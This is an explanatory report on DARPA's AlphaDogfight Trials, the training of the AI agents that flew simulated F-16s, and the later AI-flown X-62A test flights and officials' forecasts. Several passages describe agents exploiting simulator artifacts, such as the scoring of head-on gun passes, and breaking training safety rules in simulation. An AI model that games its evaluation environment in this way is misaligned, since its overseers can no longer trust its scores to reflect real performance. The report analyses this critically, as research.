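# Predictions of AI fighter pilots after DARPA's 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials

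## The August 2020 contest: how an AI agent beat an F-16 pilot 5–0

On 20 August 2020, an AI agent flying a simulated F-16 fighter beat an experienced US Air Force pilot in all five of their one-on-one gunfights. Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, had built the agent, which was software that read the state of the fight and moved the aircraft's controls. The match concluded the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition that the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had opened less than a year earlier.

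Officials soon made forecasts based on the score. In September, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said the simulations would lead to a contest between full-scale aircraft in 2024. The following March, Colonel Dan Javorsek, the DARPA official in charge, gave the reasoning in a set of slides, *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021). He pointed out that the teams had needed only months and had mostly applied known techniques, and that the biggest commercial AI companies had stayed out. He treated it as beyond debate that pilots without AI assistance would lose to an adversary who had it. His argument rests on how little effort the win took, so its strength depends on what the agent had won at.

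A dogfight, or within-visual-range combat, is close combat between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. The traditional aim is to get behind the opponent and stay there. Dogfights have become rare, and *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (Trevithick, 2020) reported that Javorsek expected them to become rarer. He valued them as a step toward harder missions, such as attacking air defenses. In 2019, DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program to automate air-to-air fighting and get pilots to trust the automation. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) sketched an arrangement in which an agent would handle the dogfight while the pilot aboard supervised several aircraft as a "battle manager".

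### Eight teams, three trials and five rounds

The trials were a low-risk rehearsal for ACE. DARPA hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) to build the simulator and run the events, and chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The smallest had four people. In the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams flew against agents that APL supplied. *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (Breaking Defense, 2020) quotes Ben Bell, who co-led Heron's team, as saying that a week before the first trial its agents "were not very good at flying at all". *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organizers' account, dates the first recognizable fighter maneuvers to the second trial, four months into the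 work. When the pandemic delayed the final, APL added an online round in May 2020 in which the teams' agents fought each other.

The final ran online from 18 to 20 August. On the first day the eight agents faced APL's own agents, which ranged from a "zombie" that flew straight and level, like a cruise missile, to one trained by playing against copies of itself. On the second day every team fought every other team 20 times. That day counted for 80 percent of the score that decided the four semifinalists, according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020). On the third day Heron's agent beat Aurora's by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed Martin's by 16 to 4. Heron's agent tended to turn straight at its opponent and shoot head-on. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* gives its record against other software as 213 kills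 and 16 losses.

The AI agent's human opponent was identified only by his call sign, Banger. He flew for the District of Columbia Air National Guard, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, and had recently graduated from the Weapons Instructor Course, the Air Force's counterpart to the Navy's Top Gun school. He sat in a mock cockpit wearing a virtual-reality headset. Each round began at a different altitude, with neither side at an advantage.

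Heron's agent, call sign Falco, won the first four rounds with quick kills around the merge, the moment when two fighters pass each other. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) quotes Banger as saying before the fifth, "The standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working." He then changed tactics, turning at nine times the force of gravity, passing 500 miles an hour and taking the fight down to 13,000 feet, where for a few seconds Falco could not get its gun low enough to shoot. Falco then got behind him and won the round. Banger lasted longer each round, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, but he never scored a hit, and no round lasted two minutes.

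### How such an agent learns

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed technical description of a finalist, the runner-up PHANG-MAN, which Lockheed Martin built. PHANG-MAN differed from Heron's winning agent in ways that help to explain the result, but both companies used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each moment the agent receives the state of the fight, chooses an action and gets a number called the reward. Over many fights, training adjusts a neural network so that it picks actions that earn more reward in total. The resulting rule for turning states into actions is called a policy.

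PHANG-MAN set its ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. It was trained with soft actor-critic, a method that searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of *r* + *αH* over the fight, where *r* is the reward, *H* measures how varied the agent's choices are, and *α* sets the weight of *H*. The second term keeps the agent exploring so that it does not settle on the first tactic that works.

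The simulator gave rewards only for damaging the opponent. An untrained agent that can't aim does no damage, so it gets no reward to learn from. Lockheed Martin's engineers therefore added "shaped" rewards for steps toward a kill, with advice from fighter pilots. One of these was a penalty of (*θ*/180)^(4/9), where *θ* is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the opponent. The penalty is 0.73 at 90 degrees, 0.28 at 10 degrees and 0.14 at 2 degrees. Turning from 10 degrees to 2 therefore reduces the penalty about as much as turning from 90 to 55, which pushes the agent toward exact aim. The engineers also penalized the agent for being in the opponent's sights and for flying too low.

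The team trained three policies separately, each with its own mix of rewards:

- The control-zone policy sought the position behind the opponent's tail from which a pursuer cannot be shaken off.
- The aggressive shooter attacked from any side, including head-on, and its reward favored close shots.
- The conservative shooter also attacked from any side, but its reward weighted near and far shots equally, so it tended to hold a scoring position even when each shot did little.

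A fourth network, the policy selector, chose ten times a second which of the three policies should fly. The three policies took up to a month each to train, and the selector took up to a week. The agent first trained against simple scripted programs. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added harder opponents, including earlier versions of the agent, and matched it most often with those it still struggled to beat. PHANG-MAN also fought a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course and won 5–0, so Heron's methods were not the only ones that could beat an expert in this simulator.

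Heron's account is thinner and comes mostly from interviews. Brett Darcey, a vice president, told Janes that the company won because it used reinforcement learning for everything from moving the controls to choosing tactics, while some rivals relied on hand-written expert rules or hybrids. Bell said in a live YouTube question-and-answer session, reported by Aviation Today, that Heron also won because Falco changed its controls only about ten times a second, compared with about 50 for most competitors. He said this made its flying smoother and forced it to line up shots that would stay good for the next few seconds.

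Press reports credited Falco with more than four billion simulations, and Behr's *AI Pilot Defeats Human in DARPA Fighter Combat Simulation* repeated the figure. *AI Versus Ace*, a news summary, described these as four billion dogfights, equal to about 12 years of combat experience. Four billion fights in 12 years would average a tenth of a second each, so those two figures cannot both be right. They are consistent if the four billion were single control steps, because at ten steps a second they would take 400 million seconds, or 12.7 years. Falco would then have fought far fewer dogfights than the headlines suggested, but its simulated flying time would still be more than fifty times the roughly 2,000 hours that Banger had flown in the F-16.

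### Why flying straight at the enemy paid

The simulated gun fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide ahead of its nose. That cone is only 35 feet across at 1,000 feet. Pope and colleagues give the damage per second as (3000 − *d*)/2500, where *d* is the distance in feet, and zero outside those limits. They do not state how much health each aircraft started with. Assuming a starting health of 1, the rule gives these times to a kill for a shooter that holds its aim:

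| Distance (feet) | Damage per second | Seconds to a kill |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 2,900 | 0.04 | 25.0 |

Changing the starting health would multiply every time in the last column by the same factor, so a shot from 1,000 feet would still kill twice as fast as one from 2,000 feet.

Two jets flying at each other at 500 miles an hour each close the gap by about 1,470 feet every second, so they cross the whole firing zone in 1.7 seconds. The total damage from a perfectly aimed pass is 1,250 divided by the closing speed in feet per second, which comes to 0.85, or 85 percent of the opponent's health. At 425 miles an hour each, one pass takes all of it. Three-quarters of the damage comes in the nearer half of the zone, so a pilot who turns away early, as pilots learn to do in training, loses the most damaging part of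 the shot while the opponent keeps firing.

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, lost the final in much this way. Pope and colleagues report that it landed 7 percent more shots than Heron's agent, but from farther away, and that it seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet while Heron's continued. In the example above, breaking off at 800 feet cuts the damage from 0.85 to 0.66. Most fights ended in the first exchange, with Heron's aircraft barely surviving. Lockheed's engineers suspected that a training shortcut was to blame. They had multiplied the aircraft's health by ten to make gunfights last longer, which they thought taught the agent to value its next position over an immediate kill. Their published equations suggest a second cause. The shaped reward for a gun shot shrinks to less than 2 percent of its full value at 800 feet, where a shot did 0.88 damage per second under the contest's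 rules. When PHANG-MAN survived the first pass, it could usually gain the upper hand, so the ranking of the two agents depended a good deal on how the contest scored that pass.

### What favored the machine

Falco's greatest advantage was information. The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise, while a human has to work these out by eye. In Sandboxx News's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, said that perceiving what the adversary is doing is the hardest part of a dogfight. APL tried to reduce this advantage with a display that showed Banger where his opponent was, but Bell himself thought the headset put the pilot at a disadvantage. The engineer Eric Squires remarked that fighter pilots do not normally train in virtual reality, in a review of the contest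 by GTRI (2020), the Georgia Tech institute whose team placed sixth.

The format suited the software too. Each fight had one opponent and one weapon, a gun that hit the instant the nose was in line. Banger also had habits that Falco lacked. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other, and Falco came within 100. The scoring rule helps explain this. Damage peaked at exactly 500 feet, and at the closing speed in the example above, an aircraft that fires until then has a third of a second left to get out of the way. In a real fight, the winner of such a pass risks a collision or an engine full of debris, but the simulator's published rules list only two ways to lose, gun damage and dropping below 1,000 feet. Bell said Falco would also risk a merge for a 51 percent chance of a kill, though Heron could make it more cautious.

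Some conditions helped Banger. He could pull nine-g turns without the physical strain that would have worn him down in a real cockpit. Falco had to stay within the F-16's structural limits, and the rules barred it from learning between rounds, while Banger could watch its earlier fights and adjust. He survived longer each time, which suggests that the agent had weaknesses a human could find with practice. Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* later reported that someone had found one.

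The participants voiced most of these reservations themselves. Banger said after the match that Falco had not been bound by the training and thinking ingrained in an Air Force pilot. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, called Falco's aim "superhuman" and the result "a giant leap", but claimed only that "in this limited area, in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works". Javorsek raised the possibility that the agent had exploited "some weird digital artifact" of the simulator. The simulated gun could plausibly be that artifact, since it kills in about a second and works best at a range where pilots are trained to be turning away.

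DARPA replied that the contest was meant to earn pilots' respect for the technology, not to settle whether AI could win a real air battle. Javorsek said he would count the event a success if it convinced just a couple of pilots. But "we pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone," he said in an interview quoted by Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*. Under ACE, the plan was to move the agents into small drones next, and then into full-size jets.

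## When AI would dogfight in a real jet: the predicted dates and the first flights

Before Heron's agent won, officials were already predicting when an AI would fight a human pilot in real aircraft. On 4 June 2020 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described a project at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) to build an autonomous aircraft that could beat a crewed one in air combat. The laboratory hoped to fly the two against each other in July 2021. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Test Fighter Drone Against Human Pilot* quotes Shanahan as saying that the team's leader, Steve Rogers, was "probably going to have a hard time getting to that flight next year".

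The project was already behind schedule. In 2018 Rogers had told Inside Defense, a trade publication, that he planned to hold the duel within 18 months. The War Zone's *Manned Fighter To Face Autonomous Drone Next Year In Sci-Fi Movie-Like Showdown* put the delay at seven months. But Inside Defense published its report in May 2018, so the 18 months would have ended in November 2019, which would make the delay 20 months.

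No public record shows that the duel took place, and later announcements make it unlikely, though a secret test remains possible. AFRL's commander called December 2022 flights on a modified F-16 a "historic first" for advanced tactical AI on a live fighter jet. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, the laboratory's machine-learning agents first flew the XQ-58A on 25 July 2023, two years after the planned duel.

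### Esper's year and DARPA's quarters

At a Pentagon conference on 9 September 2020, Esper promised "a real-world competition involving full-scale tactical aircraft in 2024". DARPA then gave Breaking Defense a more detailed schedule with earlier dates, and declined to call the events a competition between humans and AI.

DARPA preferred "human-machine teaming", with the pilot aboard as battle manager. Sensors would track the pilot's attention and stress to gauge trust in the AI. Some tests would set such a team against pilots without AI, and others would set two teams against each other. The experiment DARPA described could succeed without either side winning, though Esper's audience could expect a match with a winner.

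DARPA gave its targets in quarters of the US government's fiscal year, which begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year:

| Live dogfight | DARPA's target | Calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | Second quarter, fiscal 2023 | January–March 2023 |
| Two against one | Fourth quarter, fiscal 2023 | July–September 2023 |
| Two against two | First quarter, fiscal 2024 | October–December 2023 |

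Host's *Pentagon plans AI dogfight competition with full-scale aircraft starting in late 2022* gives the last of these as October–December 2024, a year too late. By DARPA's dates, the whole series would have ended before 2024, the year Esper gave. The two forecasts agree if Esper meant fiscal 2024, but he did not say so.

### The steps DARPA planned, and the ones it skipped

DARPA planned to fly small propeller and jet aircraft in late 2021, before the full-scale fights. The first full-scale jet was to be the L-39 Albatros, a two-seat trainer. Host reported in *US DARPA awards Calspan contract for Air Combat Evolution* that the flight-research company Calspan had a four-year, $14.1 million contract to modify up to four L-39s. Calspan would fit them with electronic flight controls that software could operate, and fly them over Lake Ontario.

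DARPA originally aimed to hold the first one-on-one dogfight in early 2023. By March 2021, about six months after setting that target, it had scheduled the L-39 dogfights for late 2023 and 2024, according to The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights*.

Work in simulation was moving faster. In February 2021, two AI-flown F-16s worked together against a single opponent in APL's simulator, with a missile as well as a gun. Javorsek explained why such results might not carry over to real aircraft. He said earlier efforts had been brittle at this step because some solutions were "over-reliant on digital artifacts from the simulation environment". For example, if the simulated jet responded to its controls slightly faster than the real one, an agent could come to depend on corrections that would take effect too late in the real jet. The small aircraft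 were to be the first check for such faults.

DARPA also wanted to know how pilots would react to an AI at the controls, and it began measuring this before any agent could fly a jet. At the University of Iowa, a safety pilot in the front seat of an L-29, another jet trainer, moved the controls as the AI directed. The test pilot, whose reactions the researchers were recording, experienced this as if the AI were flying.

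Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran ACE by the time of the first flights, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the program had skipped the small-aircraft phase and gone straight to a full-scale jet, "saving a year or more". The L-39 played a smaller part than planned. Calspan (2022) reported instrumenting and flying one to support the development of dogfighting algorithms, but there is no public record of an AI flying an L-39 in a dogfight.

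DARPA had said as early as September 2020 that it might use F-16s instead. In early 2022 it asked companies to convert a pair of two-seat F-16Ds, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA to outfit F-16D jet fighter with artificial intelligence*. Contract records collected by HigherGov show that Lockheed Martin won the work that September and was expected to finish in December 2023. That was too late for the one-on-one fights DARPA had promised for early 2023, but the Air Force already had a suitable F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

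### Why the X-62A suited the job

This was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Air Force had recently upgraded it for autonomy tests. An AI agent aboard sends its commands to a simulated aircraft, and the X-62A's control system makes the real jet move the same way. The Air Force Test Pilot School operates the jet. Its research director, Chris Cotting, said in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that his colleagues had taken a whole simulator laboratory and "crammed it into an F-16". Agents trained on a simulated F-16 could therefore keep flying something close to it.

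The arrangement also got around a legal and technical obstacle. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, pointed out that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for systems that safe flight depends on. On the X-62A, software limits called safety trips guarded against dangerous maneuvers and collisions, and the safety pilots could disconnect the agent. With these protections in place, engineers could change an agent after one flight and fly the new version within hours, which AFRL's team said did not cause airworthiness problems.

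### The flights of December 2022 to September 2023

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. AFRL counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, split between ACE and one of AFRL's own programs. Both programs' agents fought simulated opponents. AFRL's agents practiced beyond-visual-range combat, in which aircraft find each other by sensor and attack with missiles, while the ACE agents flew dogfights. Switching between the two programs' software took minutes. Four teams supplied the ACE agents: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, APL and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021.

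These flights provided the first evidence on Javorsek's warning. Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", and Valpiani later spoke of many deviations from the simulator. Neither man said publicly what the differences were. The scale of the reprogramming suggests that they needed a lot of work. The team changed agents almost daily and altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines a flight.

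In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these flights the first in-air tests of an AI-flown F-16 against a human-flown one within visual range. The crews began with the X-62A defending, moved on to attacks, and finished with the two jets meeting nose to nose. The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports that the jets came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, and officials said the agents broke none of the training rules.

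Press accounts differ on whether the 21 flights include these dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* says the agents flew 21 missions "before the dogfight phase". But official statements give 21 as the total. Kohler's describes work that ended with the dogfights, and the Defense Department update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* covers December 2022 to September 2023, the month of the dogfights, so they are most likely among the 21. The Air Force has not published a list of flights that would prove it, or said how many of December's 12 shared flights it counted.

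The same magazine article puts the aircraft's speed at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound. That would be at least 1,300 miles an hour at any height where an F-16 flies, so it does not match the official figure of 1,200 even if that was the speed of a single jet. The official figure was almost certainly the combined speed of both jets. The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies* quotes Valpiani describing "1,200 miles an hour of closure" as he explained to reporters why dogfights demand trust. Closure is the rate at which the gap between two aircraft shrinks. Two jets meeting head-on at about 600 miles an hour each would close at that rate, and each would be flying below the speed of sound.

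At that rate the gap shrinks by 1,760 feet a second, so at 2,000 feet the jets were little more than a second from meeting. That is close for a first test with people in both aircraft, but it is much farther apart than Falco's simulated passes, and the test did not include the close range at which Falco's head-on attack had worked best. Valpiani also mentioned jets "within 500 feet" of each other, but that is the minimum distance under training rules, and he seems to have meant dogfights in general.

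Like Falco, the agents were given their opponent's position and movement. The X-62A had no sensors that could track an opponent in every direction, so the team fitted pods to both aircraft, and the crewed F-16 transmitted the data to the AI. Hefron said this had always been the plan, and that the data contained noise that a simulator's would not. The tests showed that agents trained in simulation could safely maneuver a real fighter against a human who was free to react. But an enemy aircraft would not transmit its position, and the tests did not examine whether the agents could find and track an opponent on their own, which Major Lee had called the hardest part of a dogfight.

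### Which dates held

DARPA met its first date, which was to start full-scale flights in fiscal 2023. The X-62A flew with AI agents in December 2022, the third month of that fiscal year. The one-on-one dogfight came about six months after the January–March 2023 target, but it was on time under the revised schedule of March 2021, which put the first full-scale dogfights in late 2023.

The X-62A dogfight also came at least three months before 2024, the year Esper had predicted. Whether it fulfilled his forecast depends on what he meant by "competition". The aircraft were real and full-scale, and one had a human pilot, but officials did not disclose who won. The X-62A continued to fly combat maneuvers in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*, and none of that year's announced flights looks more like a public contest. Esper was slightly pessimistic about how soon the technology would be ready, and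 he described a more public event than DARPA ever planned.

DARPA had scheduled team dogfights for 2023, with two against one in the summer and two against two in the autumn. Its budget request for fiscal 2024 moved the two-against-two fights back. Aviation Week's *DARPA Seeks Increased Funding For X-Planes In 2024* reported that ACE would end in 2024 with these fights in full-scale aircraft. In April 2024 The War Zone still described experiments with several autonomous aircraft as future work. They would use VENOM, a group of F-16s that the Air Force was converting at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida so that AI agents could fly them.

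A VENOM jet did not fly under AI control until the summer of 2026. DARPA (2026) announced the flight on 16 July as part of Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the program that followed ACE and aims at combat among several aircraft beyond visual range. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and AIR's manager, told Aerospace America that the agents would start with dogfighting and go on to one-against-one fights at growing distances. "Then we start to bring in multiple wingmen," he said, with two against two and eventually four against four. His successor, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, also described the move from single aircraft to several as planned in Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*. No public record up to December 2026 shows a dogfight between teams of full-scale, AI-flown jets, and DARPA's two-against-two target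 is now three years overdue.

Using the X-62A saved time on the first fight but may have delayed the later ones. Calspan's contract had allowed for up to four L-39s, enough for two against two, but there is only one X-62A. It could have joined a crewed jet against a single opponent, but one side could not have had two AI-flown aircraft. The X-62A also was not fully equipped for teamwork. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* describes a later refit that is to add radar and let the jet work with other airborne agents. DARPA has not given these limits as the reason for the delay, and money or a shift of interest toward longer-range combat could also explain it.

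The VENOM jets should remove both limits. There are several of these jets, and Valpiani said their agents will have to rely on the same sensors as the rest of the F-16 fleet. Relying on those sensors is also a reason to start again with one-on-one dogfights, because in 2023 the opponent transmitted its position.

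## Whether AI would outfly human pilots: the claims and the evidence from flight

Officials were more confident about who would win these fights than about when they would happen. On a March 2021 slide, Javorsek called it "not debatable" that pilots without AI help would lose to an opponent who had it. The only matter he listed as still debatable was where the human should sit in the chain of decisions. The same slide quoted the political scientist Graham Allison and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who had concluded from AI victories in Go and a video game that AI would dominate humans "in any structured contest between offense and defense".

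Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall went further in December 2023, just after DARPA briefed him on its tests of crewed against uncrewed fighters. DefenseScoop quotes him as saying that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He added, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," though he thought people could still supervise the AI without intervening. He attributed the difference to reaction time, which he put at a few tenths of a second for the best pilot and a microsecond for the AI.

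These statements run together three propositions that need different evidence:

- **An AI flying alone beats a human pilot.** Testing this takes many fights in matched aircraft, against pilots of known skill, with each side starting equally often from the better position.
- **A pilot with AI help beats a pilot without it.** Both sides need a pilot, and only one of them an AI.
- **Human intervention is too slow.** Testers would have to fly the same agent with and without a person who must approve its actions, and count the fights that the delay loses.

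The 2020 contest tested only an AI flying alone, so it did not test Javorsek's claim about pilots with AI help. A pilot who can hand the controls to a winning agent should do at least as well as the agent, but only if he hands them over in time and then does not interfere. Kendall expected people to fail at this. In 2020 DARPA planned to fly pilots with AI against pilots without it, but it has announced no result from such a contest.

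Kendall's figure of a microsecond is also misleading. A processor can finish a step of arithmetic that fast, but Falco changed its controls only about ten times a second, so it could take up to a tenth of a second to respond to an opponent's move. That would make it a few times faster than a good pilot, not "orders of magnitude" better, and both would then have to wait for the aircraft to roll and turn. The difference still matters in a dogfight, because two jets closing at 1,200 miles an hour come about 530 feet nearer in three-tenths of a second.

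It matters less at long range, where Kendall expected uncrewed fighters to mostly operate. He argued more convincingly that in complex fights, pilots with too much information simplify their decisions, which computers will not have to do (DefenseScoop, *Air Force's Kendall*, 2024). A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) argues that advances in drones have not removed the need for a human in the loop, and lists distrust and technical errors among the remaining problems. Both positions could be right, because requiring human approval could lose some fights and still be worthwhile.

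### The result that officials withheld

When Kendall spoke, the X-62A had already fought a crewed F-16, but he did not say whether DARPA's briefing had covered those flights, simulations or both. Simulation is the safer reading, because in April 2024 Hefron told reporters that the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation but declined to give the outcome of the flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials withheld the win-loss ratio for "national security reasons". Their secrecy doesn't show whether the AI won or lost, since either result would be useful to an adversary.

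Hefron also argued that asking who won missed the purpose of the tests, which was to show that engineers could test such agents safely in air combat. Some of the fights did begin with one aircraft at a disadvantage, so a raw total of wins would depend on how many set-ups favored each side, but a score for the even starts alone would avoid that problem. Valpiani gave reasons for wanting such a score. He told reporters, including The War Zone, that dogfighting made a good test partly because the Air Force knows what winning and losing look like. His definition of trust required an agent both to obey the rules and to achieve the objectives of the fight. Officials have reported that the agents obeyed the rules, but Hefron said only that they "performed well" in the fighting.

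Some websites report an AI victory anyway. *The Setup*, a web article on AI in air combat, gives a score and attributes it to a DARPA press release of May 2024. But DARPA announced the dogfights on 17 April 2024, and its announcement contains no score. The article also says Kendall sat in the back seat on his later flight, but he sat in the front. DARPA's summary of the program still named no winner in April 2026, and no official result has been made public since.

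Shield AI, which had bought Heron, made the most extreme claim. Its co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone in April 2024 that its fighter agent won 99.9 percent of engagements. A rate that precise implies at least a thousand fights. The X-62A had flown only about two dozen dogfight missions by early May, which would be fewer than 300 fights even at a dozen per mission. If Tseng meant the figure literally, most of the wins must have come in simulation.

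### Kendall's flight of 2 May 2024

The most specific official description of how well the agents fought in the air comes from Kendall, who rode in the X-62A's front seat on 2 May 2024. He told a conference the following week that the crew had flown "about 10 or a dozen different situations", each of which he started by pressing a button on his stick. Three versions of the agent took part. They maneuvered for a shot with a short-range missile or the gun, though nobody fired live weapons. He said in Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight* that at one point the two jets were chasing each other in a circle, each trying to get into position to launch a missile.

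The opponent was an Air Force F-16 pilot with "two or three thousand hours of experience". Kendall called it "roughly an even fight" and said the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. He also said the technology was "not quite ready yet". *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, the Air Force's account by Hatch and Kozaitis, reports that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during several test runs, but it gives no result.

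This is one passenger's description of a demonstration, and he was already planning to buy more than 1,000 AI-flown jets. Although holding an expert to a draw would be a considerable achievement for the software, he did not say how many fights each side won. Even six wins in 12 fights would be statistically consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 21 to 79 percent. Three versions of the agent shared the fights, so one could have won most of its four or so while another lost most. He was guessing about less experienced pilots, since none flew against the agents that day.

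The two sides may not have been flying at full effort either. In *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, an Associated Press report from Edwards, Copp (2024) wrote that the jet flew at more than 550 miles an hour and that Kendall felt five times the force of gravity. In a level turn at that speed, a jet turns about 11 degrees a second at five g and about 20 at nine g, the load Banger pulled in the simulator. If five g was the peak, the crew may have held back for Kendall's sake. Copp also wrote that some versions of the AI were "already beating human pilots", but gave no score or named source. That is compatible with Kendall's account of an even contest, since each side would win some fights.

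In December Kendall had called the AI's wins routine, and in May he called the fight even. Even if the December briefing was about simulation, too many other conditions changed to conclude that leaving the simulator made the difference.

### Why 5–0 and "roughly even" cannot be compared

| | Final of August 2020 | Flight of 2 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Heron's Falco | Three versions, makers undisclosed |
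| Human pilot | Banger, over 2,000 hours, in a virtual-reality headset | Unnamed, 2,000 to 3,000 hours, in an F-16 |
| Weapons | Gun | Short-range missile or gun |
| Starting positions | Five, neither side favored | Ten or a dozen, details undisclosed |
| Closest reported distance | Within 100 feet | Within 1,000 feet |
| Result | 5–0 to the AI | "Roughly an even fight", by Kendall's account |

The missile alone makes the contest different, because Falco won by aiming a gun with a very narrow field of fire more steadily than anyone else, and a guided missile needs less exact aim.

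Safety rules were an even bigger change between the 2020 trials and the live dogfights. Besides setting a 500-foot minimum distance, the Air Force's training rules forbid gun shots from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail (a head-on shot is at 180). In Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, Javorsek said that both simulated aircraft "were violating routinely" these limits in 2020. Before the live dogfights, the team trained its agents to follow the rules, avoid collisions, and shoot only inside permitted zones with a clear line of fire. Because the rules forbid the attack Falco used most, a live agent had to win some other way, against a pilot who had spent his career under the same rules. The rules presumably still applied in May 2024, when the Secretary of the Air Force was aboard.

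Hefron also said the simulations had lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, and that the team added them before the live dogfights. This is hard to reconcile with Air & Space Forces Magazine's 2020 report that Falco had stayed within the F-16's limits and pulled no more g than a real F-16 could.

Both statements can be true. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes an F-16 pilot's stick input as a "request" to the flight control system, which moves the control surfaces and normally prevents the jet from exceeding about nine g. An agent using a simulated stick could therefore stay within that limit without having learned it. Pilots must observe other limits themselves, because a real airframe can safely bear less load when it rolls while pulling g or carries heavy stores under its wings. Hefron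 may have meant these limits, or he may have been referring to ACE's later simulations rather than the one in which Falco flew. Either way, the live agents flew under restrictions that some of their simulated predecessors did not have.

### Finding an opponent who does not help

The live agents kept one of Falco's advantages, because in 2023 the crewed F-16 sent them its position and movement over a data link. Search, an Air Force test pilot, notes that the link supplied fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors can produce megabits of data a second for software to interpret. A radar can also give the wrong range and speed, an infrared camera can lose an aircraft that stands out poorly against the sky, and a warning receiver can report threats that are not there. In a turning fight, an opponent keeps leaving the cone of sky that a nose radar covers. Kendall's flight probably used the same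 link, in which case the human pilot held the AI to a rough draw while his jet was sending it his position.

Later descriptions of the arrangement differ. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, a spokesman at Edwards says human operators locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfights while the AI flew. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) says earlier tests relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. Hefron's account is the best guide to 2023 because he ran the program and explained the link in detail within months of the flights. None of these accounts describes the AI finding the opponent by itself.

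In April 2026, in tests called HAVE HEAT, AI agents first used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A to an airborne target (Kohler, 2026, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The sensor, Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, detects the heat of other aircraft and emits no signal of its own. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. The target was a T-38, a two-seat jet trainer, and the agent's task was to reach a "tactical intercept position".

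An intercept ends about where a fight would begin, so completing one is a lesser achievement than winning a fight. Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin has reported that the T-38's pilot tried to escape or fight back. The agents completed 27 intercepts, but their success rate is not publicly known because neither organization has disclosed how many attempts failed. It is also not known whether an agent could keep track of a target that turned hard and left the pod's field of view. A gun shot requires both the target's direction and its distance, and distance is harder to get from an infrared image.

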